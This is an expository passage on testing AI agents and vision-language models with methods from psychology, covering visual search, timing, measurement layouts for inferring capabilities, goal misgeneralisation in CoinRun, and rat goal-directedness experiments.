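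Psychlab counts reaction time in game steps, and the game runs at 60 steps per second when a person plays. At 30 steps per second, the same person's times would come out differently. Leibo and colleagues therefore compare only the shapes of the reaction-time curves, and their results don't show how many milliseconds faster or slower UNREAL is than a person.

### Visual search in vision-language models

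Researchers have since given search tasks to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. These models don't move a gaze that researchers could time, so most studies measure how accuracy changes with set size.

In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) asked models which quarter of an image contained a target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. GPT-4o found a digit of a unique colour 85% of the time, and adding up to 99 other digits made no difference. Its accuracy fell as digits were added when it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, or a particular combination of colour and digit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did best when colour alone identified the target, but it was less accurate than GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 did poorly throughout.

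In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models, and asked whether each image contained a plain yellow square or, in 3D scenes, a plain yellow cube, among up to 255 other shapes. When the target had a unique colour, people's reaction times hardly rose with the number of shapes, and the models made errors on fewer than 5% of images. In conjunction searches with several kinds of other shapes, the models' error rates reached 40–50% in the largest displays.

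The models had to answer with a single digit without reasoning first, so they could not check the shapes one by one. Their accuracy still fell as the number of shapes (the set size) grew. A set-size effect in accuracy can therefore arise without item-by-item search, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as a sign of human-like attention.

Zhang and colleagues also compared error rates across 18 types of display. The types that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order. But some displays are probably harder for any observer, so the models and people could show this correlation even if they process the displays very differently.

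One pair of displays distinguished the processes better. Each display had 128 shapes, including the yellow square. The others were 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares in the first display, and 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles in the second. The second display is more varied, but a person who looks only at yellow shapes has 43 to check, compared with 65 in the first. The second kind of display was easier for people but harder for the models, so the models evidently did not benefit from ignoring blue shapes.

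The models' errors also depended on whether a target was present. In the hardest 3D search, they missed up to 79% of the targets but were almost always right when there was no target. A model that nearly always answers "absent" would get the same result without searching. In other conjunction searches, they leaned towards "present". *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar bias in weaker models, which often answer "false" by default and so look accurate when the target is missing. People were slower but more accurate when there was no target. The model results are averages over three models, so they may not describe any one exactly.

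### Why do models confuse combinations of features?

The binding problem is the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong together. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) looked for its cause inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. A network could represent a red T with a pattern of activity used only for red Ts, or it could combine a pattern for "red" with a pattern for "T". In the combined scheme, a red L and a black T would each share half of the red T's pattern. The researchers worked out how similar the patterns for different objects should be under each scheme. The model's patterns matched the combined scheme better, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.63, and the study traces the errors to interference between overlapping patterns.

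Practice can reduce the problem. Burden and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on finding a 2 among 5s or a 5 among 2s, using 10, 100 or 1,000 examples. Its accuracy improved, even with 50 to 99 other digits, although it had trained with at most 49. It also improved at finding a T among Ls, but not at finding a combination of colour and digit. No amount of this training made the target pop out. UNREAL had trained with rewards on its search task from the start, so its flat reaction times may reflect practice as well as the design of its network.

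### Reasoning tokens as a substitute for reaction time

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) had models look for a red T among up to 32 letters. Some models generate reasoning before they answer, and Wick used the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in it as a rough equivalent of reaction time. When the other letters were all black Ts, every model was perfect. When they were red Ls and black Ts, GPT-4o and o4-mini fell to about 50% in the largest displays, which is no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 98% right.

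Accuracy was again uninformative for the best models, but the token counts varied. In the feature search, GPT-5.5 generated about the same amount of reasoning for every set size. In the conjunction search, it added 5.0 tokens per letter when the target was present and 2.9 when it was absent. People show the opposite pattern, taking an extra 9.2 ms per item when the target is present and 25.7 ms when it is absent. Wick suggests that the models may do more to confirm a target they have found than to check that there isn't one.

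That reversal may be specific to the task. Wick also had GPT-5.5 search for a T among Ls in displays where all the letters were black. It used 12.5 more tokens for each additional letter when the T was absent and 3.8 more when it was present. Humans also show a larger increase when the target is absent.

In the feature search, token counts stayed flat even though the displays became just as crowded, which suggests that the model doesn't simply write more about a busier picture. Wick also blurred the letters to test whether small shapes were the problem. GPT-5.5 used no more tokens on mildly blurred displays than on sharp ones, and the count rose only when the letters were little more than smears.

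Token count is a poor measure of difficulty for a model that decides whether to reason. Claude Opus 4.8 typically used about five tokens per image in the conjunction search, so its count was almost the same for easy and hard displays. In a test with short bars, when every bar was vertical and the question was whether any was tilted, Claude was right on only 51 of 100 images. GPT-5.5 was right on all 100, but it used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when every bar was tilted and the question was whether any was vertical. GPT-5.5's difficulty therefore showed only in its token count, and Claude's only in its accuracy. Part of the effect may come from language, because one question used the word "tilted" and the other "vertical".

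### Learning to learn

In the 1940s, Harry Harlow tested whether monkeys could get better at learning. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. It had six trials with each pair, and the objects swapped sides at random between trials. After a lot of practice, the monkeys guessed on the first trial, then stuck with their choice if it had hidden the food and switched if it hadn't. A monkey that did this perfectly would find the food in 5.5 of 6 trials on average, while one that always chose the same side would find it in 3.

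*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) turned this into a task in which an agent looks at one of two pictures. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, report that a trained agent learned in much the same way as Harlow's monkeys, even with pictures it had never seen. The researchers had frozen its network's connections before the test, so the agent must have kept the result of its first choice in the network's activity, which works as a short-term memory. DeepMind added a Harlow task to Psychlab in February 2019, according to DeepMind Lab's release notes.

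### Timing with and without a memory

Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019), in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, used Psychlab to study how agents measure time. Two flashes appeared on the monitor, between 10 and 100 frames apart. The agent then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. One agent had an LSTM and the other had no memory.

The agent with the LSTM became almost perfect, even on intervals it had never practised. Activity in its network rose between the flashes and then fell back to its starting level, like a timer counting up and then down.

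The agent without a memory also learned the task, though more slowly and less accurately, by using its gaze to track time. After the first flash, its gaze moved along a fixed path across the screen. At the second flash, it turned onto another path that reached the target at about the right moment. The distance its gaze had travelled indicated how much time had passed. Similarly, an Animal-AI agent can turn to face hidden food instead of remembering where it is. Holding the agent's gaze still between the flashes should make this method fail but leave the other agent's internal timer largely unaffected.

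The agent without a memory also made the more human-like errors. It waited too long after the shortest intervals and not long enough after the longest ones, as people do, and a statistical model of human timing roughly fitted its results. Human-like errors alone therefore don't show that an agent keeps time internally. The agent may still resemble animals, since rats that had to time an interval also developed fixed sequences of movements lasting about as long.

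Deverett and colleagues' result also weakens the idea that UNREAL failed its three tasks because an LSTM can't learn to combine information over time in Psychlab. Their agent had an LSTM too and had to remember the first flash to measure the interval.

### Tests of memory with new pictures

*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) used Psychlab for four of its 13 memory tasks. It tested agents on stimuli absent from their training and at a different scale, such as a longer delay. Agents would fail with new pictures if they had memorised particular ones, and at the larger scale if their memory was too small.

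The best agent combined an LSTM with a searchable store of past moments. On the harder tasks, every agent did worse in tests than in training, and the drop was larger for tests beyond the training range than for tests within it. The best agent did worse than a plain LSTM agent on one Psychlab task, in which an agent sees a digit and then has to find it among four. All the agents did poorly on this task, so the comparison is weak evidence about which memory is better.

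*Semantic HELM* (2023) tested another agent on continuous recognition, a task that can require remembering up to 50 objects in an episode. An agent that always gives the same answer earns a reward of about 30, so only a higher reward suggests that an agent is using its memory.

### Is Psychlab still maintained?

Psychlab is still available, but DeepMind appears to have stopped developing it. The latest version in DeepMind Lab's release notes dates from December 2020. The code last changed on 4 January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software that listed 64 open issues for the project in 2025. DeepMind hadn't formally archived the project, and its page was still online in July 2026. The page offers only source code, which users have to compile themselves, and the build files are specific to Linux.

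In newer work on timing, *Chronocooked*, Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026) name Psychlab as the closest earlier work but use a simpler environment, a small grid-world kitchen, partly because biologically realistic networks can struggle with complex 3D worlds. The agent puts an onion in an oven and has to collect the soup after a fixed time, with no signal that it is ready. Agents with enough memory learned the tasks, but the researchers found no quantitative evidence that the agents timed intervals as people do. An agent can get the soup without any sense of time by trying the oven at every step, so the researchers record when it begins the unbroken run of attempts that ends with the soup. An agent that starts trying immediately gets a zero, even if it delivers the soup every time.

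## Inferring separate capabilities from patterns of success and failure

An agent in the Animal-AI arena may fail to find food behind a wall for different reasons. It may keep no record of the food once it is out of sight, keep a record but lose it after two seconds, or remember the food but get stuck on a ramp. A researcher has to separate these explanations by comparing the agent's results on tasks with different demands.

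Each explanation predicts a different pattern of failures. An agent with a poor memory should fail more often the longer the food stays hidden. A poor navigator should fail more often when the food is far away, even if it is in plain view. An agent without object permanence should do well with visible food and badly with hidden food, however short the delay. A few pairs of arenas can test for one of these weaknesses at a time. But a large battery varies distance, delay, food size and obstacles all at once, and one agent may have several weaknesses.

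In 2023 Burden and colleagues proposed a type of statistical model, the measurement layout, for this problem. It explains an agent's successes and failures by linking the demands of each task to the agent's capabilities and biases.

### From a profile to a chance of success

A measurement layout describes each task by its features, which are measurable properties of the arena, such as the distance to the food or how many seconds the food stays hidden. It describes the agent by a cognitive profile, which contains capabilities (such as memory), biases (such as a tendency to turn right) and robustness, meaning how little the agent's results vary for no apparent reason. Formulas called linking functions use the features and the profile to calculate the probability that the agent will pass.

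For a single demand, the probability of success is

σ(capability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and equals 0.5 when capability and demand are the same. A capability is therefore in the same units as the demand, like a threshold in Psychlab. An agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres reaches food 20 metres away half the time. It nearly always reaches food much closer, and almost never food much further away.

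Most tasks make several demands. If no ability can make up for the lack of another, the layout multiplies the probabilities:

P(pass) = σ(c₁ − d₁) × σ(c₂ − d₂) × … × σ(c_k − d_k)

An excellent memory doesn't help an agent that can't climb the ramp, and in the formula one factor near 0 makes the whole product small. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a ramp, the factor is 1 when the feature is absent and the agent's chance of managing it when it is present. The formula adds a left-right bias inside the brackets, which raises the chance of success when the food is on one side and lowers it when the food is on the other. Finally, the layout blends the product with a constant, and the agent's noise level determines the constant's weight.

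Suppose that only navigation and memory matter. Agent A has a navigation capability of 2 and a memory capability of 6, and agent B has the reverse. The food can be near (a demand of 1) or far away (4), and it can stay hidden for a short time (1) or a long time (4). When the food is far away and the delay is short, agent A's chance of passing is

σ(2 − 4) × σ(6 − 1) = 0.119 × 0.993 ≈ 0.12

| Task | Agent A (poor navigator) | Agent B (poor memory) |
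|---|---|---|
| Near, short delay | 73% | 73% |
| Far, short delay | 12% | 64% |
| Near, long delay | 64% | 12% |
| Far, long delay | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

The agents have opposite weaknesses but the same average score, and the hardest task doesn't distinguish them either. They differ only on tasks that are demanding in one way and easy in the other. If the food in a test battery always stayed hidden longer when it was further away, no statistical method could distinguish the agents.

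### Working backwards from results

In practice, the researcher knows the results and wants to find the profile. Bayes' rule makes this possible by comparing how well each candidate profile predicts what the agent did. Suppose that A and B are the only possible profiles and seem equally likely at first. The agent then passes a task with distant food and a short delay, and fails one with nearby food and a long delay. An agent with profile A would produce these two results with probability 0.12 × 0.36 ≈ 0.04, and one with profile B with probability 0.64 × 0.88 ≈ 0.57. The probability that the agent has profile B is now

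0.57 / (0.57 + 0.04) ≈ 0.93

A second pair of results like this one would raise it above 0.99.

Real layouts allow a continuous range of values for each part of the profile. Burden and colleagues used a program called PyMC, which samples many possible profiles, taking more from regions that fit the agent's results well. The average of the sampled values is the estimate, and their standard deviation measures its uncertainty. The researchers fitted the layout to each agent separately, so they didn't need a population of agents for comparison.

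### The competition entrants

Burden and colleagues first analysed 68 entrants to the 2019 Animal-AI competition, using 69 tasks that required little more than going to food. Each entrant's profile consisted of navigation ability (0 to 5.3), visual ability (0 to 1.9), left-right bias and noise. More distant food required more navigation ability, and food directly behind the agent counted as 50% further away. Smaller food required more visual ability.

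Two entrants, Juohmaru and AirbrainNM, both passed 54% of the tasks. The layout put navigation at 2.50 ± 1.08 for Juohmaru and 1.50 ± 0.70 for AirbrainNM, and vision at 0.92 ± 0.44 for Juohmaru and 1.32 ± 0.40 for AirbrainNM. Juohmaru may therefore navigate better but see less well than AirbrainNM, though the uncertainties are too large to be confident of this.

The researchers overlook this uncertainty when they compare two weaker entrants, Thursday and MadStorks, which passed 30% and 28% of the tests. They consider Thursday a much better navigator whose bias toward the right hurt its results, but the estimates of navigation ability, 0.71 ± 0.50 and 0.39 ± 0.33, overlap heavily. Each agent's 69 passes and failures provide little evidence for estimating four quantities.

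To test whether the profiles could predict new results, the researchers repeatedly held back a random 20% of the tasks and fitted the layout to the rest. They measured the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. They compared the layout with a baseline that predicted the agent's average success rate for every task. The layout predicted better than the baseline for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the tasks.

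The published formula limits the success rate it can predict for the best agents. Visual ability can't exceed 1.9, so even with the largest food the visual factor can't exceed σ(1.9) ≈ 0.87, yet Trrrrr and ironbar passed 99% of these tasks. A steeper curve would remove this limit. When a formula subtracts a demand directly from a capability, the choice of units affects the curve's steepness, so researchers need to check that choice against the data.

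### Synthetic agents with known weaknesses

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entrants, so Burden and colleagues couldn't use these results to check whether the profiles were correct. They therefore split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results on 2,188 arenas from O-PIAAGETS, the object-permanence battery. Team B tried to work out the agents' profiles from those results without knowing how Team A had designed the agents.

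Each synthetic agent was a rule for generating passes and failures, such as "pass 95% of the time, but only 10% if there is a death zone", and did not move around an arena. Some were reference agents with a fixed pass rate. The "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but a specific weakness, such as poor eyesight or trouble with ramps. Others passed only one or two designs of hidden-food test. Two "fraudster" agents simulated having no object permanence and going to where the food was last seen.

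The seven capabilities in Team B's layout were object permanence, memory, vision, movement on flat ground, and handling ramps, platforms and death zones. The layout also included a left-right bias and a noise level. The table lists five of the agents, with Brier scores for predictions from the layout and from each agent's average success rate.

| Agent | Team A's design | Passed | Team B's conclusion | Brier score, layout | Brier score, average |
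|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Object permanence, but usually fails if there is a death zone | 53% | Object permanence; weak with death zones | 0.067 | 0.250 |
| 12 | Object permanence, but drawn to the right | 63% | Drawn to the right; unsure about object permanence | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| 15 | Fraudster | 99% | Object permanence; no particular weakness | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| 17 | Object permanence, but a poor memory | 79% | Poor memory and somewhat weak object permanence | 0.090 | 0.166 |
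| 23 | Passes tests of navigation and three-cup tests only | 51% | Weak object permanence; weak with platforms | 0.012 | 0.250 |

The researchers judged that Team B had described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well with the Achilles heel agents. The layout estimated that Agent 6 had an 8% chance of handling a death zone, close to the true 10%, and that its other capabilities were almost perfect. Taken alone, the agent's 53% pass rate across the arenas could easily suggest that it had half-learned to track hidden food.

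The numerical estimates were less impressive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for object permanence was 0.28. If the true values had been spread evenly over that scale, guessing 0.5 every time would have given an error of about 0.29. They were not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but the researchers' description of their errors as modest seems generous. For the 13 agents that Team A had built entirely from features in Team B's layout, the error fell to 0.13.

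The layout predicted new results better than the average success rate did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five, including both fraudsters. The researchers attribute the fraudsters' results to their very high pass rates, since it takes a lot of evidence to bring a prediction close to 100%.

Agent 23 shows that good predictions do not prove that a profile is correct. The layout's Brier score for this agent, 0.012, was its best for any of the 30 agents. Team A had designed the agent to pass only those hidden-food tests with three cups, which happened to be the only hidden-food tests without platforms. The layout had no feature for the design of the test, so it attributed the failures to weak object permanence and to difficulty with platforms, which the agent did not have. The layout's predictions would probably be wrong if an experimenter added platforms to the cup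 arenas.

### Naming the right features in advance

A measurement layout can only attribute a failure to factors the researcher has included. Agent 8 usually failed when the wall hiding the food was very green. Team B had left out wall colour, and concluded that the agent had a slight weakness with death zones.

The fraudsters exposed the same limitation with successes. Going to where the food was last visible works in every cup and grid arena, and Team B's layout had no feature for whether the food had moved since then. Suppose it had included a feature m, equal to 1 if the food had moved out of sight and 0 if it had not, together with a capability a for finding food that has moved. It could then have multiplied the chance of passing by

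1 − (1 − a) × m

This factor is 1 when the food hasn't moved and *a* when it has. A fraudster would get an *a* near 0. However, only 36 arenas were chick arenas with hidden food, and the fraudsters' rule failed in only some of them, so the estimate would depend on very few results. A better battery would include many more of these arenas. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick arenas more weight when an agent does well on the other designs. Both remedies require someone to think of the shortcut first.

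The researchers advise checking whether the estimates stay uncertain, because persistent uncertainty can mean that the layout lacks an important capability or bias. This check would not have detected the fraudsters. The layout's estimate of object permanence for agent 15 was wrong, but its standard deviation was only about 1.5 on a scale that runs to roughly 50.

Even with the right features, two capabilities can be hard to separate if the demands on both depend on the same feature. In Team B's layout, the demand on memory was the time that food stayed hidden. Burden and colleagues also describe the demand on object permanence as that time multiplied by the number of possible hiding places. This makes three places for four seconds as demanding as six places for two seconds, which is a strong assumption. The layout also required good memory for success at object permanence. Agent 17 had full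 object permanence but a poor memory, and Team B underrated its object permanence. The method needed to distinguish an agent like this, which loses track of food because of the delay, from one that never represents hidden food at all.

Multiplying the probabilities can also be a mistake. One ability can make up for another, as when an agent keeps facing the hidden food instead of remembering where it is. In a three-cup arena, an agent that climbs well but has no object permanence should still choose the right ramp a third of the time by guessing, but the layout predicts a success rate near 0, apart from what it attributes to noise. Giving each type of task its own guessing rate would be a more natural way to handle this.

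### Factor analysis and item response theory

Psychologists have older methods for inferring abilities from test results, but these usually need many test-takers. Factor analysis explains correlations between people's scores on different tests by a smaller number of underlying factors. The researcher doesn't have to name the abilities beforehand, but two abilities that always occur together in the people tested will look like one. Item response theory estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Its simplest version also uses σ(ability − difficulty), but it infers a question's difficulty from who got it right, while a measurement layout takes the demand from a property of the task. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a version with several dimensions to compare AI models and people. It gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark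 four weights for how much it depends on each ability. A measurement layout can be fitted to a single agent, but *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) points out that one agent's results can't determine whether differences in success arise because the agent has more of an ability or because that ability carries more weight in the tasks. Data from many agents could help to separate the two.

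### Demand ratings for newer models

*Beyond the high score* (2025) applied measurement layouts outside Animal-AI, to entries in the Melting Pot contest, in which groups of agents share a simulated world and may have to cooperate. The contest score is the average reward per agent, rescaled so that 1 matches the best baseline and 0 the worst. The study used the demands of each situation to infer separate abilities related to cooperation from that score.

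Language models present a different problem, because the reasoning a question needs can't be measured the way the distance to food can. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which uses written rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, and people checked part of the process by comparing ratings. According to *Scales++* (2025), which uses ADeLe's scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, the rater was GPT-4o and the ratings run from 0 to 5.

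Researchers can use the ratings to see what a benchmark actually tests. For example, a model may fail a reasoning test because the test also requires a lot of specialist knowledge that the model lacks. The researchers also build an ability profile for each model by comparing its successes and failures with the ratings. They then train a separate program to predict from the ratings whether the model will answer a new question correctly, and report that this works for kinds of questions that the program was not trained on. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

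Having a language model rate the demands makes the method usable on thousands of ordinary questions, but the ratings are less certain than demands that can be measured directly, such as a distance of 12 units in the arena. A score of 3 for logical reasoning may not reflect what makes the question hard for another model.

The fraudster problem also arises here in a new form. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) explains that the ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly. A model that has memorised the answer, or picked it up from a clue in the wording, doesn't need those abilities but would still get credit for them in its profile. Rewording the questions or removing the clue would test for this.

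*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* combines demand ratings with measurement layouts to judge which jobs an AI system could do. It treats how the demands combine as the central modelling choice. When a task requires understanding a customer's complaint and calculating a refund, multiplying the probabilities of success on each demand makes sense, because skill at arithmetic can't make up for misunderstanding the complaint. But a system that knows the company's rules by heart may not need to reason about them, so adding the abilities together may fit better.

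*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* measures propensities, or what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. The profiles of the Animal-AI entrants already included one simple propensity, a bias to the left or right, but were based on the assumption that every agent was trying to get the food. If an agent could find hidden food but preferred to explore the arena, its failures would show up in the layout as poor navigation, poor vision or noise.

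## Testing what an agent pursues

An agent that doesn't retrieve food from behind a wall may be unable to reach it or may not be seeking food. Capability tests assume that the agent is seeking food. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, points out that observers can infer an animal's desires from its behaviour only if they already know its beliefs, and its beliefs only if they know its desires. An experimenter can address this problem by making either the beliefs or the desires obvious. When food is in plain view on an open floor, the agent has very little to work out, so its behaviour depends mostly on whether it is seeking food.

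### Motivation checks in the Testbed

The first two levels of the Animal-AI Testbed, which place food in an open arena and offer a choice between rewards, can be used to check an agent's motivation. If an agent reliably passes both but leaves the better food when it is behind a wall, lack of interest is not a good explanation. Dreamer-v3 passed only about a quarter of the level 1 tests, so its low scores on later levels are weak evidence about its memory or tool use.

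An agent that fails level 1 may still be seeking food but see or steer badly. Its recorded path can help show why it failed. Trrrrr, for example, circled on a large ramp instead of searching for food. Such an agent might still go straight to food in an empty arena, so the safest check uses the same arena as the test, ramps included, with the food in view.

An agent that takes the larger of two pieces of food half the time may be indifferent to size, unable to see the difference, or in the habit of going to one side. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can swap the sides at random and gradually make the larger piece bigger. An agent that couldn't see the difference should start to choose the larger piece more often, while an indifferent agent should stay at 50%. An agent with a habit will keep going to the same side.

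### Separating three cues

Suppose the rewarded object in training is always green, large and on the left, while a small blue object on the right earns nothing. An agent collects the same reward whether it heads for green objects, large objects or the left. To find out which cue the agent follows, the experimenter freezes the network and recombines the cues.

| Test | Left object | Right object | Seeks green | Seeks large | Goes left | Follows most cues |
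|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small blue | Large green | Right | Right | Left | Right |
| 2 | Large blue | Small green | Right | Left | Left | Left |
| 3 | Small green | Large blue | Left | Right | Left | Left |

Each candidate goal predicts a different pattern over the three tests. The last column shows the pattern for an agent that adds up the cues and goes to the object with two of the three. Tests 1 and 2 alone would not distinguish this agent from one that seeks large objects.

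Each test should be run repeatedly. An agent that chose at random would go to the right at least 15 times in 20 only about 2% of the time, so 20 runs would reveal a fairly strong tendency. The experimenter should also show each object alone, because an agent that ignores a small green object when there is nothing else to approach may not be able to see it.

An agent that always goes left may be turning to its own left or returning to one part of the arena. Starting it from the opposite side, facing the other way, would distinguish between these explanations.

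### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known case in which cues that coincided in training were later separated is from CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

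Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities in new surroundings but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would have hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicted, so it may have attracted them a little. The researchers also made the end wall permeable to test whether the agents were heading for the wall or just moving right. Agents carried on through the wall all 114 times they reached it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation but describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, whereas the permeable-wall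 test suggests that it had learned to move right.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level.

In another replication, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved right, with or without jumping. The difference is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was seeking coins. The agent was better at surviving than the program, so it had more opportunities to hit a coin by accident. Testing the same agent with the coin made invisible is a better baseline because it keeps the agent's skills the same. In one level,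 the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues also built an agent that got the coin in 71.70% of the levels without receiving any reward in the new ones. It formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward in training, and a person chose the correct one, supplying information that the training levels had left out.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. They found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all. It may therefore be misleading to say that the original agents preferred the end of the level to the coin, since they may not have noticed the coin.

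Researchers don't always distinguish an agent's goals from its capabilities. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, and when the researchers moved the goal or the lava, it got stuck. The study presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition it is a failure of capability, because the agent didn't competently go anywhere else.

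The choice of training arenas can make an agent less likely to learn the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two ways of choosing them in grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly varied arenas learned the wrong goal. Agents did better when training favoured arenas where they fell furthest short of the best possible reward. This is plausible because an agent with the wrong goal loses the most reward in the few arenas where the cues conflict.

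### Which cue wins?

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite on a much larger scale, with shape influencing agents' choices more than colour overall. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal object and others had two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair. The two studies used different mazes and objects, so neither result shows which cue a new agent will follow.

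Two agents with the same final task can also pursue different things because of what they learned before it. Brown and Young's agents continued to favour features of their first goal object after training on a second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew, and they learned much less about the new feature. Animals show a similar effect, called blocking. A rat that has learned that a noise predicts a shock learns little about a light that later accompanies the noise.

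### Psychlab's lure experiment

Leibo and colleagues used Psychlab to test whether the size of objects affects which of two rewards the UNREAL agent learns to pursue. UNREAL chose an object by looking at it, which ended the trial. The target, on the left, gave a reward of 2, and the lure, on the right, gave a reward of 1. UNREAL tended to learn to look at the target when the objects were the same size, but it tended to settle on the lure when the lure was larger, although it earned half as much per trial.

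The researchers attribute this to UNREAL's faster learning about large objects. It learns first that the lure earns a reward, and then gets stuck with that choice. They describe it as a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve. But if UNREAL looks at the target with probability p, its average reward per trial is

2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Any increase in p raises the reward, so the lure isn't a trap in the strict sense. Learning can still slow almost to a halt. For a simple agent that learns by adjusting the probability of each choice, the average push towards the target is proportional to

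p(1 − p) × (2 − 1)

This is 0.25 when the agent chooses each object half the time, but only about 0.01 when it chooses the target once in 100 trials. An agent that quickly starts choosing the lure most of the time rarely gets the better reward, so it learns about that reward very slowly.

A perceptual limit is a less likely explanation, because UNREAL also learned to look at a small target when there was no lure. It might still have failed to notice a small target beside a large lure. UNREAL's final performance was significantly worse with the large lure, which counts against the possibility that choosing the lure brought more reward over time. Episodes have a fixed length, and a large object may be quicker to look at, so the lure would bring more reward per minute if choosing it took less than half as long.

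The trained agent may not have been choosing by size, because the large lure was always on the right. The experimenter could test this by freezing the network and swapping the objects' positions. An agent that had learned to look right would then choose the small object. Showing the small object alone would test whether UNREAL could see it and look at it.

These tests can establish what the agent prefers, but not how the preference arose. To find that out, the experimenter needs to change the training. Some trials could show only the target, so that UNREAL regularly received the reward of 2. If it then chose the target even with the large lure present, the original agent had probably stopped improving because it had too little experience of that reward. Alternatively, an agent could first train with equal-sized objects and continue training after the lure was enlarged. If it still preferred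 the target, it would be able to resist large objects, and the order of learning would explain the original result.

### Belief and desire in rats

Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an action is goal-directed only if it rests on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. They test for the belief by changing whether the action causes the outcome, and for the desire by changing the outcome's value.

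Contingency degradation tests the belief. Suppose that pressing a lever gives a rat a 5% chance of food in the next second, and not pressing gives it none. The effect of pressing is the difference between the two probabilities:

P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.05 − 0 = 0.05

The experimenter then also provides food 5% of the time when the rat doesn't press. Pressing still leads to food as often as before, but it no longer makes food more likely. A rat that presses because it believes pressing produces food should press less. Lynn Hammond found in 1980 that rats did press less.

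Outcome devaluation tests the desire. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the first experiment of this kind, from 1981. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then gave some rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, while other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. In the test, the lever no longer produced anything, and the rats that had linked the pellets with illness pressed less than the others. Because no pellets arrived, the rats had to rely on what they already knew. Otherwise, they could have stopped because pressing now brought something unpleasant.

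Rats don't always pass this test. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, reports that they tend to press less after moderate training but may keep pressing after extensive training. Researchers call this persistent behaviour a habit, meaning that the situation triggers the action whatever the outcome is now worth. In humans the effect of long training is less clear. Five attempts by Sanne de Wit and colleagues to create habits this way failed, according to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*

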